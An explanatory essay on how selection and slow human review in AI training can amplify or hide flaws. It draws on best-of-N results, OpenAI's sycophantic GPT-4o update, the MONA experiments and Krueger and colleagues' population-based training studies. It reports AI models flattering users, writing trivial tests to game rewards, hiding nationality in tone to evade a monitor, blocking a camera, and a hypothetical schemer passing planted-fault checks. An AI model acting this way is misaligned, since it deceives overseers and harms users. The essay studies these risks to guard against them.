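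Kwa and colleagues' theorems also describe very strong selection, and a choice among eight is weaker than that. The outcome they call catastrophic leaves the true value no worse than before, so the company would have wasted its effort but not harmed its customers. Worse outcomes are possible. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example of the strong form in which large errors tend to occur where the true value is low. In that example, raising the threshold drives the true value to its minimum, and does so faster when the power-law tail of the error is lighter. How the errors relate to the true value can therefore matter as much as how heavy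 the tail is.

Thin tails don't guarantee a good result either. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which only mediocre candidates have any error in their scores, and that error averages zero. Strong selection on the score then picks mediocre candidates, because error never raises the scores of good ones. Something similar would happen with a coding agent if hiding mistakes only helped models that made many of them.

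Kwa and colleagues offer a little evidence about which kind of error is common. They examined two open reward models, which score text by predicting what people would prefer. One model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, and a search for text with extremely high scores found none. Business results may be different, since a few huge customers can dominate revenue, and Kwa and colleagues point out that financial returns are known to have heavy tails. The company can protect itself by capping what any one customer contributes to a model's score, because a bounded error satisfies Russo and Zou's condition. But with a cap, a deleted database may count about as much as a minor problem, so the developers would have to look for disasters separately.

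When a language model produces several answers and a reward model picks the best, a little selection on an imperfect score commonly helps and a lot hurts, but even a little can hurt. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that performance tends to rise and then fall as the number of answers grows, and that combining several reward models reduces the problem without removing it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible patterns, including one in which any selection at all makes the true result worse.

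*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains why the turning point can come early. Selection depends on the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers, and incorrect answers can get the highest scores if their scores vary more, even when their average is lower.

Whole models can behave the same way. Suppose half of the company's candidates are honest, and their customer scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 5. The other half hide errors, which customers sometimes discover and sometimes don't, so their scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 15. If the company keeps the top half of candidates (one bit of selection), 69 per cent of the survivors are honest. If it keeps only the top eighth (three bits), about 44 per cent are honest, which is less than before any selection.

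### Rare virtues

The amplification bound also applies to good properties, so P(good | selected) is at most P(good)/q. If one candidate in a million has a valuable habit, such as reliably stopping before doing anything irreversible, the best of eight has at most an eight-in-a-million chance of having it, even with a perfect judge. The company would need about three million candidates for a 95 per cent chance of finding one with the habit. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, 2025) and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) reach similar conclusions about choosing among a language model's answers. The method works only if the model already produces good answers often enough, and it needs more samples as good answers get rarer.

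If selection is too weak to make a rare flaw likely, it is also too weak to find a rare virtue. A company that relies on weak outer-loop selection for safety has to get its agent's competence elsewhere, in practice from pretraining and reviewers' approval, which also set the base rates of the flaws. If the company compares more candidates to make up for a weak agent, each doubling of their number raises the maximum probability of a rare flaw as well as that of a rare virtue.

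Both properties have the same ceiling, but a property gets near it only if it raises the score. Hiding error messages reduces bug reports immediately, so it can benefit from nearly the full factor of eight. Stopping before an irreversible mistake helps a few customers in a typical quarter and slightly annoys the rest, so the same review may give it no advantage or even put it at a disadvantage.

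## What human judgment and delay add

A developer might keep an agent whose logs show that it declined to delete a live database, even if another candidate has a better customer score. The bounds on selection don't account for such reasons. Defenders of human-mediated pressure think that these reasons matter a great deal and that a slow outer loop gives people time to find them.

### From a result to a change in training

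Before a result can affect the next model, somebody has to observe it, explain it, decide how to respond, and then change the training, the guidelines or the deployed model. People can stop a bad habit at any of these steps.

Developers who see a result can check more than the score. If bug reports fall by a third, they can read the agent's code, phone some customers or check the server logs. They may also find that the measurement is broken. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares methods in which a language model writes reward functions (the formulas that score a simulated robot during training), trains a robot on each, and revises the best ones. In one part of the work, a vision model scored video clips whose camera angle hid the outcome it was supposed to judge. People who watched the clips noticed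 the problem and rendered them again.

Competing explanations of a result predict different things, so a person can test them. If the agent now makes fewer mistakes, the server logs should show fewer crashes. If it only hides its mistakes, bug reports should fall but crashes shouldn't. Explaining one candidate's result also helps in judging the others. Suppose two of the eight models hide error messages and have the two highest scores, and a developer who reads a model's code finds the trick nine times in ten. If nobody reads the code, the company is certain to keep one of the two. If the developer rejects the winner but examines the runner-up afresh, the chance of keeping an error-hider is 19 per cent, because the developer could miss the trick in either model. If finding the trick once is enough to recognise it anywhere, the chance drops to 10 per cent.

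The person making the decision can reject a success achieved by bad means, even if no rule forbade those means in advance. Rejecting it usually means losing something, so the person needs the authority to give up the renewals that the error-hiding model would have brought in. It also helps to write down the reasons so that others can check them. If the stated reason is "Candidate five recovers better from failed installations", a colleague can test it next week, and next quarter's data may contradict it. A note that candidate five had the best score gives the colleague much less to check.

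The developers can also undo a change by restoring an earlier model exactly from its saved file. To do this, they need a saved version without the fault and must be willing to lose whatever else has improved since.

Human review removes the flaws that people notice, so the flaws that remain are more often ones that people miss. Suppose 90 per cent of the models that hide errors delete the error messages, and reviewers catch 95 per cent of these models. The rest reword the messages to sound harmless, and reviewers catch only 10 per cent of them. Review then removes more than 85 per cent of the models that hide errors, but two thirds of those left reword the messages. Discarding models doesn't create more that hide errors this way, but penalising models in training for what reviewers object to might.

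### Waiting for slow harms

Some harms appear too slowly for a quick test to catch. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay on AI alignment, gives the example of leaded gasoline. It made engines run more smoothly at once, but only a large test lasting decades would have revealed the harm. A coding agent could write software that works on delivery but that nobody can maintain two years later. That agent would do well in a weekly review of customer satisfaction. A review after two years could take the maintenance bills into account, but a quarterly review would be little better than a weekly one at catching the problem. Delay helps only if the harm appears before the decision and somebody is measuring it.

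Waiting also shows whether first impressions last. After a 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with the chatbot change over time. A longer wait also brings in more customers, which reduces the effect of luck on the scores.

The main harm from waiting depends on which system is in use meanwhile. If a flawed agent harms ten customers a week and the company reviews it only once a quarter, it harms 130 before anyone acts, compared with ten under a weekly review. The company can avoid most of this by trying a new agent on a small group of customers first. But a small trial may miss harms that are rare, or that appear only when many people use the agent together.

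Delay also makes it harder to tell which change caused a problem. Suppose the developers make ten changes in a quarter and the agent gets worse. The cause could be any one of the changes or any of the 45 pairs, and a single before-and-after comparison can't distinguish between them. If the developers reverse one change at a time and the harm takes a quarter to show, testing all ten takes two and a half years. They could test the changes in parallel on separate groups of customers, but they would have less data on each. A company that released one change a week would often find the cause much sooner.

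Delay can therefore make human judgment less reliable. People can best explain a result when it arrives soon and little has changed, so a slower loop may give developers more time to think but less evidence about what caused the result.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

The best-documented case of people overseeing this kind of selection and getting it wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that exploits quirks in the people who judge it, especially through flattery and agreement, so that its answers look better without being better. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

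The episode is only partly a case of pressure through people, because some outcome pressure went directly into the inner loop. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers. People then had to decide whether to release the result.

OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the new version. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts before the public sees it, generally looked good, though none of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy. A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version, suggested that people liked it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and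 style.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these subjective flags alone. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who commented on the post-mortem the day it was published, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

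The testers had observed the problem, but they hadn't explained it well enough to argue against a favourable A/B test result. That result was also weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests draw on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up, so it would be expected to do well whether or not its answers had improved.

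OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It watched the early signals for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The whole episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people were using the product each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

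### What the New York Times found

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) investigates the update, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It supports the outline of the post-mortem and adds how the company chose the model. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, then tested on users the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. A version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Choosing one model from a handful takes two or three bits of information, so the last stage of selection carried about as little information as the coding company's quarterly review.

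OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. In that case, the people who knew why HH felt off had no reliable way to give their reasons to whoever made the decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but neither OpenAI nor the Times names the person who made the final decision.

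OpenAI's teams had trouble working out what had caused the sycophancy, even though only days had passed. The Times reports that they attributed it to too much weight on conversations users had liked. The post-mortem gives a more cautious explanation: several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

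The accounts differ most on the rollback. OpenAI said that users were back on an earlier version with more balanced responses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, called GG and released in late March, was also too sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly said the same about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's improvements over older versions in mathematics, science and coding, so it kept GG as the default until August. It then replaced GG with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

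The delay may have done a lot of harm. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. GG can't have caused all of these cases, and at least one began before the April update. But a safer default came out about five months after Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from users in March.

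OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. Testers now have the power to refuse a release, which they lacked in April. But they remained under pressure. In October, Turley told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

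### Experts who kept what worked

OpenAI's testers had to judge an entire chatbot. People also made frequent mistakes in a much simpler task, where they could watch every result and change anything they liked. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed 30 people at four American research universities, mostly doctoral students, who had experience with reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to train an agent in a game called Hungry Thirsty. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can't eat while it is thirsty.

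The participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and wrote a reward function of four numbers, one for each combination of the agent being hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained an agent, looked at its scores and behaviour, and revised. On average they tried about four reward functions, so choosing the final one applied roughly two bits of selection.

Sixteen of the 30 participants (53 per cent) submitted a reward function that didn't encode the task. Even an agent that maximised it perfectly would have done the wrong thing in at least some layouts of the grid. One participant gave the highest reward for being neither hungry nor thirsty, and a small positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under those rewards was to stand at the water and drink for ever. Most participants also ranked how good each state was. They overlooked that an agent adds up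 its rewards over time, so a small reward collected at every step can be worth more than a large one that takes a long walk to reach.

Booth and colleagues also reported that 68 per cent of experts (15 of 22) overfitted their reward functions, tailoring them to the algorithm and settings they had been using. The figure excludes experts who tried only one reward function or whose final choice failed even in easy layouts. The researchers used three standard algorithms to retrain agents on every reward function each participant had tried. They counted a final choice as overfitted if a reward function the participant had abandoned did clearly better with at least one of the three algorithms. In one case, agents trained on the abandoned function spent about 138,000 of a possible million steps without hunger, compared with about 1,000 for agents trained on the final choice.

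That definition of overfitting is broad, since a lead of 20,000 steps out of a million with only one algorithm was enough to meet it. Nobody had asked the participants for a reward function that would work elsewhere, either, and the $10 bonus depended on the combination they submitted. The 53 per cent figure is stronger evidence against relying on human judgment, because it counts people who failed to express what they wanted in a very simple world. Some of them may have been unlucky, though, because the game placed food and water at random for each new agent. The two landed in opposite corners, which is the hardest case, a third of the time, so someone who trained three agents had about a 30 per cent chance of never seeing it.

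The participants talked aloud as they worked, which gives some idea of how easy their choices were to understand. Half of them named an error at least once before changing the reward. One realised he was punishing the agent for its walk back to the water. Others chose numbers more or less arbitrarily and kept them if the agent did well. A person saw every result before the next training run, but when that person had no explanation, the procedure was close to a script that keeps whichever numbers score best.

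The study covers one small game, and language models now write many reward functions. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with the same game and some of the same reward functions. Its 11 practitioners chose between ready-made reward functions instead of writing their own, so it isn't a replication. They saw an expert's ranking of twelve recorded runs and had to pick the reward function that fitted it better. Without help they picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. Six spent longer without help than with it and still did worse, so extra time alone was not much use to them.

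When the participants also saw a score for how closely each reward function agreed with the expert's ranking, they chose correctly 93 per cent of the time. Adding a chart of the disagreements brought this to 95 per cent. People evidently judge much better when they are shown the consequences of a choice. The experiment somewhat overstates how useful these aids would be in practice, because the "expert" ranking came from the game's true measure of success, and nobody has such a measure for a coding agent. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) instead derives the terms of a reward function from objectives that people state first, which would give each term a purpose that others could check.

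### Visible failures and quiet ones

Defenders can reasonably reply that the failures in both cases were easy to see and that the people involved could reverse them. Users complained about HH immediately, and OpenAI replaced it within five days. Anyone who watches an agent drink forever can tell that its reward function is wrong, and can fix it with another short training run. In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, seven reported that an agent had exploited a loophole in their most recent reward function and that they had closed it. On this view, the outer loop is safe because people can correct their bad choices before much harm follows.

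The comparison between HH and GG weakens this answer. HH flattered people so crudely that they posted the results as jokes. GG had a milder form of the same fault and stayed in service for months. How quickly OpenAI acted seems to have depended on how obvious the fault was, which is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Complaints are also unreliable when a model's fault is that it pleases people. The loudest critics of HH were users who disliked flattery, while the people in most danger from a validating chatbot were often returning to it for hours a day.

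Reversal has limits of its own. OpenAI could restore an old file, but not the months that some users had spent with the model.

Robots provide a more controlled test of how well people can judge results by watching. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched clips and rated whether the robot had done its task. The correlation between their ratings and the benchmark's scores was 0.78 for a robot arm doing simple jobs such as pressing a button, 0.36 for robots assisting a patient, and 0.26 for humanoid robots.

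In those last two settings, human judgment helped with the humanoids but would have done little for the patient. Nine humanoid policies earned more than three quarters of the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly when they were supposed to walk or crawl. In the patient setting, a robot that scored well at scratching an itch at one point pressed on the person's arm with over 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Force is hard to judge from a video, so a reviewer who saw only the clip would have added little protection, however carefully they watched. A force reading beside the video would have shown the danger.

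### Telling a fix from a cover-up

When a fault disappears after developers try to correct it, they have either fixed it or made it harder to see. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives the example of a software executive who pays developers for fewer error messages and gets programs that fail silently. The essay mainly criticises training on human ratings of an AI's behaviour, which it predicts will select for whatever people systematically overlook. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to grasp the ball.

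A commenter objected that the essay treats iteration as either working or failing. Training on human ratings fixes some problems and hides others, the commenter argued, and might fix enough of them to make the difference. The essay's author replied that companies will correct the easily visible problems anyway, for commercial reasons, so extra research on the method adds little. This reply is about where researchers should spend their time, but a developer whose bug count is falling still needs to know whether problems are being fixed or hidden.

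The measure that revealed the fault usually can't show whether a change fixed it or hid it. Suppose the coding company tests ten changes meant to reduce the number of bug reports its agent causes. Unknown to the developers, two fix the agent's mistakes, three hide them and five do nothing. Bug reports fall with each of the first five changes. The test has ruled out the useless changes, but the odds that a remaining change fixes mistakes rather than hides them are still 2 to 3.

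A test that played no part in the search can better distinguish real fixes from cover-ups. If the developers compare bug reports with independent crash logs, and this catches four in five cover-ups, the chance that a passing change is a real fix rises from 40 to 77 per cent. The logs lose this value once the developers start revising the agent until it does well on them too.

The company could also plant known faults in practice projects and count how many the agent reports. Because the developers know where the faults are, they can count any unreported ones against the agent. This would probably expose a simple habit of hiding errors. In April 2025, OpenAI had no basic check of this kind for sycophancy, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022. HH got through the review without any model having to conceal anything, because no release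 test checked for sycophancy.

A schemer, which behaves well in order to be deployed, would be a much harder case. If it could tell practice projects from real ones, it would report every planted fault and hide real faults when that served its purpose. Reviewers would accept its explanations and record good reasons for keeping it. Waiting would help only if the model made a mistake or an independent measurement detected the damage, and a deployed model could act throughout the delay. Even if the developers caught it, they would need a saved version without the hidden goal, and there might be none if the goal arose in the pretrained model that all the company's candidates share.

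## How slow outcome feedback can restore the incentives that approval removed

Approval-based training aims to remove any incentive for an agent to set up tricks that would benefit it later, including tricks no reviewer would recognise. Catching an agent that hides errors removes only that one behaviour. Outcomes can restore the incentive by changing what reviewers approve of or by determining which models are kept. Researchers have tested a version of each mechanism, though with automatic procedures instead of human reviewers.

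### What MONA takes out of the objective

MONA, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, is easiest to understand next to ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent works through a task in steps and earns rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. Ordinary training adjusts the choice at step 1 to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Training therefore reinforces a step that earns nothing itself if it sets up a large reward later. Myopic (short-sighted) training sets γ to zero, so only r₁ affects the choice at step 1.

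A purely myopic agent would have no reason to do groundwork. MONA therefore adds an approval term, A, the supervisor's estimate of how much a step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training maximises r₁ + A₁ at step 1, r₂ + A₂ at step 2, and so on. The agent can still learn long plans, but training encourages them only as far as each step looks useful to the supervisor in advance.

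MONA is meant to stop *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate state, reward and approval. The agent can still gain by misleading the supervisor about the current step, so MONA doesn't prevent flattery. It also doesn't rule out a multi-step trick that the agent finds by accident. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such tricks, which is reasonable for a single training run. But a company that trains eight models and keeps the best one will tend to select for accidental tricks that raise measured performance.

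The supervisor can base approval on written rules, human ratings, a language model's opinion, a research project or anything else, but should not base it on direct observation of what the agent's action led to.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. It earned reward for the share of those tests the program passed. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Its programs earned a high reward but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent received the same feedback on each step, but the program's reward didn't count towards the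 test-writing step. It earned less reward and wrote better programs. The ordinary agent was also scored on every step, so those scores alone were not enough to prevent this behavior.

### Approval based on a frozen model's decisions

Farquhar and colleagues also tested what happens when approval depends on outcomes. In their task, an agent reads a loan application, writes a summary that should leave out the applicant's nationality, and then accepts or rejects the loan from the summary alone. The researchers used artificial applications and made it correct to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one. Checking whether income exceeded expenses gave the correct decision 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitoring model penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted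 at nationality.

With ordinary training, the agent scored above 0.4 and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. Given two applications that were identical except for nationality, it described the English teacher's finances more doubtfully than the Welsh teacher's. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the agent's reward fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap made little difference to its score.

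The researchers then kept the myopic objective but changed the source of approval. Originally, a language model rated the summary. They replaced it with a frozen model, which training no longer changed, that read the summary and decided on the loan. The reward for that decision became the summary's approval. This seems a sensible way to base approval on facts. The agent gains nothing from its own later decision, so it has no reason to develop a code with its future self.

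The hacking came back quickly anyway. The agent again conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on nationality even though the model never saw it. The agent and the frozen model did not need to develop a code together, because the frozen model already responded to tone.

A further analysis of ordinary training supports this explanation. The researchers gave the ordinary agent's summaries to a frozen Gemini model and compared its decisions with the agent's. Early in training, the frozen model did nearly as well as the agent, so the first version of the trick worked on a reader that had never trained with the agent. Later in training, the agent developed summaries that it could interpret much better than the frozen model could.

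The coding agent's customers resemble the frozen model in this respect. They aren't cooperating with the agent, but a reassuring message may make them less likely to report a fault. If the agent's approval scores depended on their complaints, training could teach it to write such messages.

The experiment compares only two sources of approval, a rater that saw no loan decisions and a frozen model that made one for each summary. It shows that hacking can return when approval depends fully on outcomes, but not how much dependence it takes. It is good evidence that passing outcome feedback through a third party isn't enough to make it safe. But the feedback was fast and automatic, so the experiment doesn't test whether slow, occasional feedback has the same effect.

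### Short-sighted learners under an outer loop

An outer loop can also restore the incentive by selecting which learners survive, even if the inner loop remains myopic. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied learners that can change their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by modeling its readers better or by making them more predictable. If training rewards only the current prediction, the recommender should have no incentive to change its readers.

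For the outer loop, Krueger and colleagues used *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of ordinary training steps, called the interval, it ranks the learners and replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, including their parameters. It then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate, and the cycle repeats.

In one of two very simple tests, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But if its guess for one number is above 0.5, the other number will be exactly zero at the next step, which makes it easy to predict. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now. A learner fails the test if it accepts this larger error to get a smaller one later.

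The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. The reward depends on both moves:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current reward and takes a full point off the next one. A learner that always defects gets −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The inner loop trained only on the current reward, so the researchers expected learners to defect. Cooperation counts as failure here because it means the learner is acting for the sake of future rewards.

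The learners almost always passed both tests without an outer loop, but often failed under population-based training with a large population. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the prisoner's dilemma. Learners in larger populations failed more often because those populations were more likely to include an unusually far-sighted learner, which the outer loop then copied. Failures were also more common when the outer loop ran at shorter intervals, which gave it more opportunities to act.

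The outer loop scored learners only on the last step of each interval, and it could produce cooperation even when the interval was a single step. The researchers think this happens because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it is already benefiting. The outer loop compares whole learners, and the cooperators tend to be in better circumstances.

Two further experiments separated this effect from that of a longer time horizon. When the researchers used a different outer loop, which trained on total reward over the interval, learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. They also tried Q-learning without an outer loop. In this setup, Q-learning kept a running average of the reward for each move. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only after the researchers had chosen a starting position and an initial memory that made this possible.

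A quarterly review could lead to the same mistake. Suppose one of the coding company's models gradually drives away its most demanding customers. By the end of the quarter, the remaining customers are easier to please, so the model's average score is higher. The developers may credit the model with better work, even if they look only at scores from the final week.

### A recommender that changed its readers

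Krueger and colleagues simulated this kind of change in a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers were more likely to return if they liked the top article, and seeing an article always increased their interest in its topic. A small neural network learned to predict which article each reader would click. The researchers ran 20 trials, each with 20 networks, and compared ordinary training with population-based training, which copied the most accurate networks every ten steps.

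The outer loop made the networks accurate sooner, but it also shifted the mix of readers and their interests faster, and moved interests further overall. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of reader remained. The researchers had built some change into the simulation, so the readership changed without the outer loop too. But the outer loop caused more change than ordinary training at the same level of accuracy, which is the evidence against it.

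This was true only when accuracy was above 60 per cent. Below that, the outer loop was associated with less change than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the opportunity. If so, a company could find its review process harmless with a weak model but not with a stronger one. The simulation is crude, and the results depended on readers leaving or returning faster than their interests changed.

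The researchers also tested a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves learners between several copies of the environment during training. If a learner gives up reward now for more later, the later reward goes to whichever learner takes its place. In the two simple tests, this reduced failures nearly to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with a one-step interval, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

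In the recommender, context swapping made no significant difference to how much the readership changed under population-based training. Without population-based training, it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping was unsuitable because the copies diverged, so the best recommendations for one group of readers might be wrong for another.

The coding company could try something similar by moving its candidate models between groups of customers every week. A model that drove away demanding customers would then pass its easier customers on to a rival. But a model that wrote software that was hard to maintain would pass that on too, and the rival would get the blame. Context swapping therefore removes the reward for manipulating the future and also the reward for careful preparation. The company's customer groups would probably also differ, as the recommender's did.

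### How far the result applies to a human review

Population-based training copies parameters, so it passes a learner's habits intact to the next round. If the coding company trains its candidates from the same pretrained model each quarter, an accidental habit disappears with the model that had it, unless the recipe or the revised guidelines tend to produce it again. But the company also copies parameters if it saves money by starting the next candidates from the current winner. Krueger and colleagues say population-based training has more control than most outer loops because it copies parameters and selects repeatedly during a training run.

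Its outer loop also runs far more often. If selection happens every ten steps, 300 steps in the recommender would include 30 rounds of selection. The coding company would need seven and a half years to hold 30 quarterly reviews.

No person reviewed the results between rounds, either. A reviewer could have objected to losing most types of reader, but only if they could see who had left, because the recommender's rising accuracy looked like success on its own.

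The prisoner's dilemma also made far-sighted behaviour easy to find. Each learner began with a random tendency to cooperate or defect, so about half were more likely to cooperate than defect from the start. The amplification bound offers almost no protection against a habit that common. The experiment shows that selection can preserve a common habit while the inner loop trains against it, but it is much weaker evidence that selecting among eight models would turn up and preserve a rare one.

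A quarterly review should restore much less of the incentive than population-based training did. But Krueger and colleagues' results refute the claim that a short-sighted inner loop guarantees a short-sighted product. They can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be in a human review, because no person made any of the selections.

The effect of the interval somewhat supports the claim that slow pressure is safer. In both tests the far-sighted choice earned less immediate reward, so the inner loop trained against it between rounds of selection. MONA can have the same effect. In *Camera Dropbox*, a simulated grid world, an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and the task ends when a camera detects the box going in. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes. Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked the camera,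 and MONA training replaced this with the intended behaviour.

A slow outer loop gives approval training time to undo bad habits in this way, but only if reviewers penalize those habits. If reviewers can't tell that an agent is hiding errors, a longer interval doesn't help approval training remove the habit. If they mistake hidden errors for good style, approval training strengthens the habit for the whole quarter.

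Slow feedback can also do harm by rewarding longer plans. In Camera Dropbox, agents learned to block the camera more often when training took more future steps into account. Suppose a model makes customers' software depend on its own unusual tools. It loses customers for a month as a result, then gains renewals for two months because customers find it hard to leave. The model would lose a comparison after one week but could win one after a quarter. Less frequent reviews apply selection fewer times, but each one can favour a more patient strategy if it counts results over the whole period.

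The coding company could also test the finished agent directly for far-sightedness. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, which comes from the same research as the prisoner's dilemma test, proposes using that test on language models. The model has to be given its goal somehow, and if a prompt explains the game, the result may depend on the wording. The proposal therefore recommends briefly training the model on immediate rewards in the game instead, and it treats cooperation after that training as a serious warning.

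The result could still be hard to interpret. A commenter pointed out that a model might look far-sighted because it is imitating a far-sighted person from its training text. A model with a hidden goal might instead recognise the test, which its training text probably describes, and defect to pass. The proposal includes no results.

### When a reviewer's experience counts as an outcome

Reviewers can't forecast the value of a step without knowing something about how similar steps turned out. If all such knowledge counted as outcome feedback, no approval could satisfy MONA's rule. Farquhar and colleagues instead describe a range of ways to produce approval, which they list roughly from safest to least safe:

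| How the supervisor judges a step | Tricks that training could still reward |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Steps that wrongly look useful for the supervisor's own plan |
| Predicts the step's value if the agent continues | Steps that wrongly look useful for the agent's plan |
| Relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Tricks that the predictor foresees but doesn't explain |
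| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or for real, and scores the result | Tricks that the supervisor completes without noticing |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Nearly any trick that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task for real | Any trick that ordinary training would reward |

Farquhar and colleagues used the approach in the second row for their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases. The loan experiment with the frozen model illustrates the danger of the approach in the fourth row. They left it to others to measure how safety changes across the range.

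The list covers the approval of a single step, but it doesn't directly cover a reviewer who learned from last quarter's results and now scores a new model. To classify that case, it helps to ask which scores would have been different if one hidden error had led to a crash instead of going unnoticed.

If a reviewer waits a week to see whether the customer's server crashes before scoring a step, the outcome can change that step's score. This is outcome supervision, even though a person gives the score. Updating the scoring guidelines every morning from complaints about the model in training is nearly the same. Monday's result can't change the score of Monday's step, but it can change Tuesday's score for the same habit in the same agent. The agent can then learn what works on customers, one day late.

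With a quarterly revision based on earlier models, the crash would not affect the current model's scores, only how reviewers score the next model. Each model's training therefore satisfies MONA's rule, because the model can't raise its own scores by influencing customers. This setup is also much safer than the frozen-model experiment, in which the agent could try many summaries and learn from the result of each. Here, the inner loop can search only for proposals that reviewers like. The guidelines can encourage a trick that works on customers only after it has appeared in an earlier model and impressed somebody.

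However, the sequence of models can adapt to results even if no individual model does. For example, developers might admire the tidy code of a winning model that hides errors, and recommend it to reviewers. The risk is greater if the developers don't know why the model did well. In Farquhar and colleagues' example, a supervisor uses a prediction market to judge loan summaries. Traders notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, so the supervisor approves the summary without knowing why the forecast is high. A guideline such as "customers renew more often when error handling is short" has the same weakness, because it gives reviewers no reason they can test.

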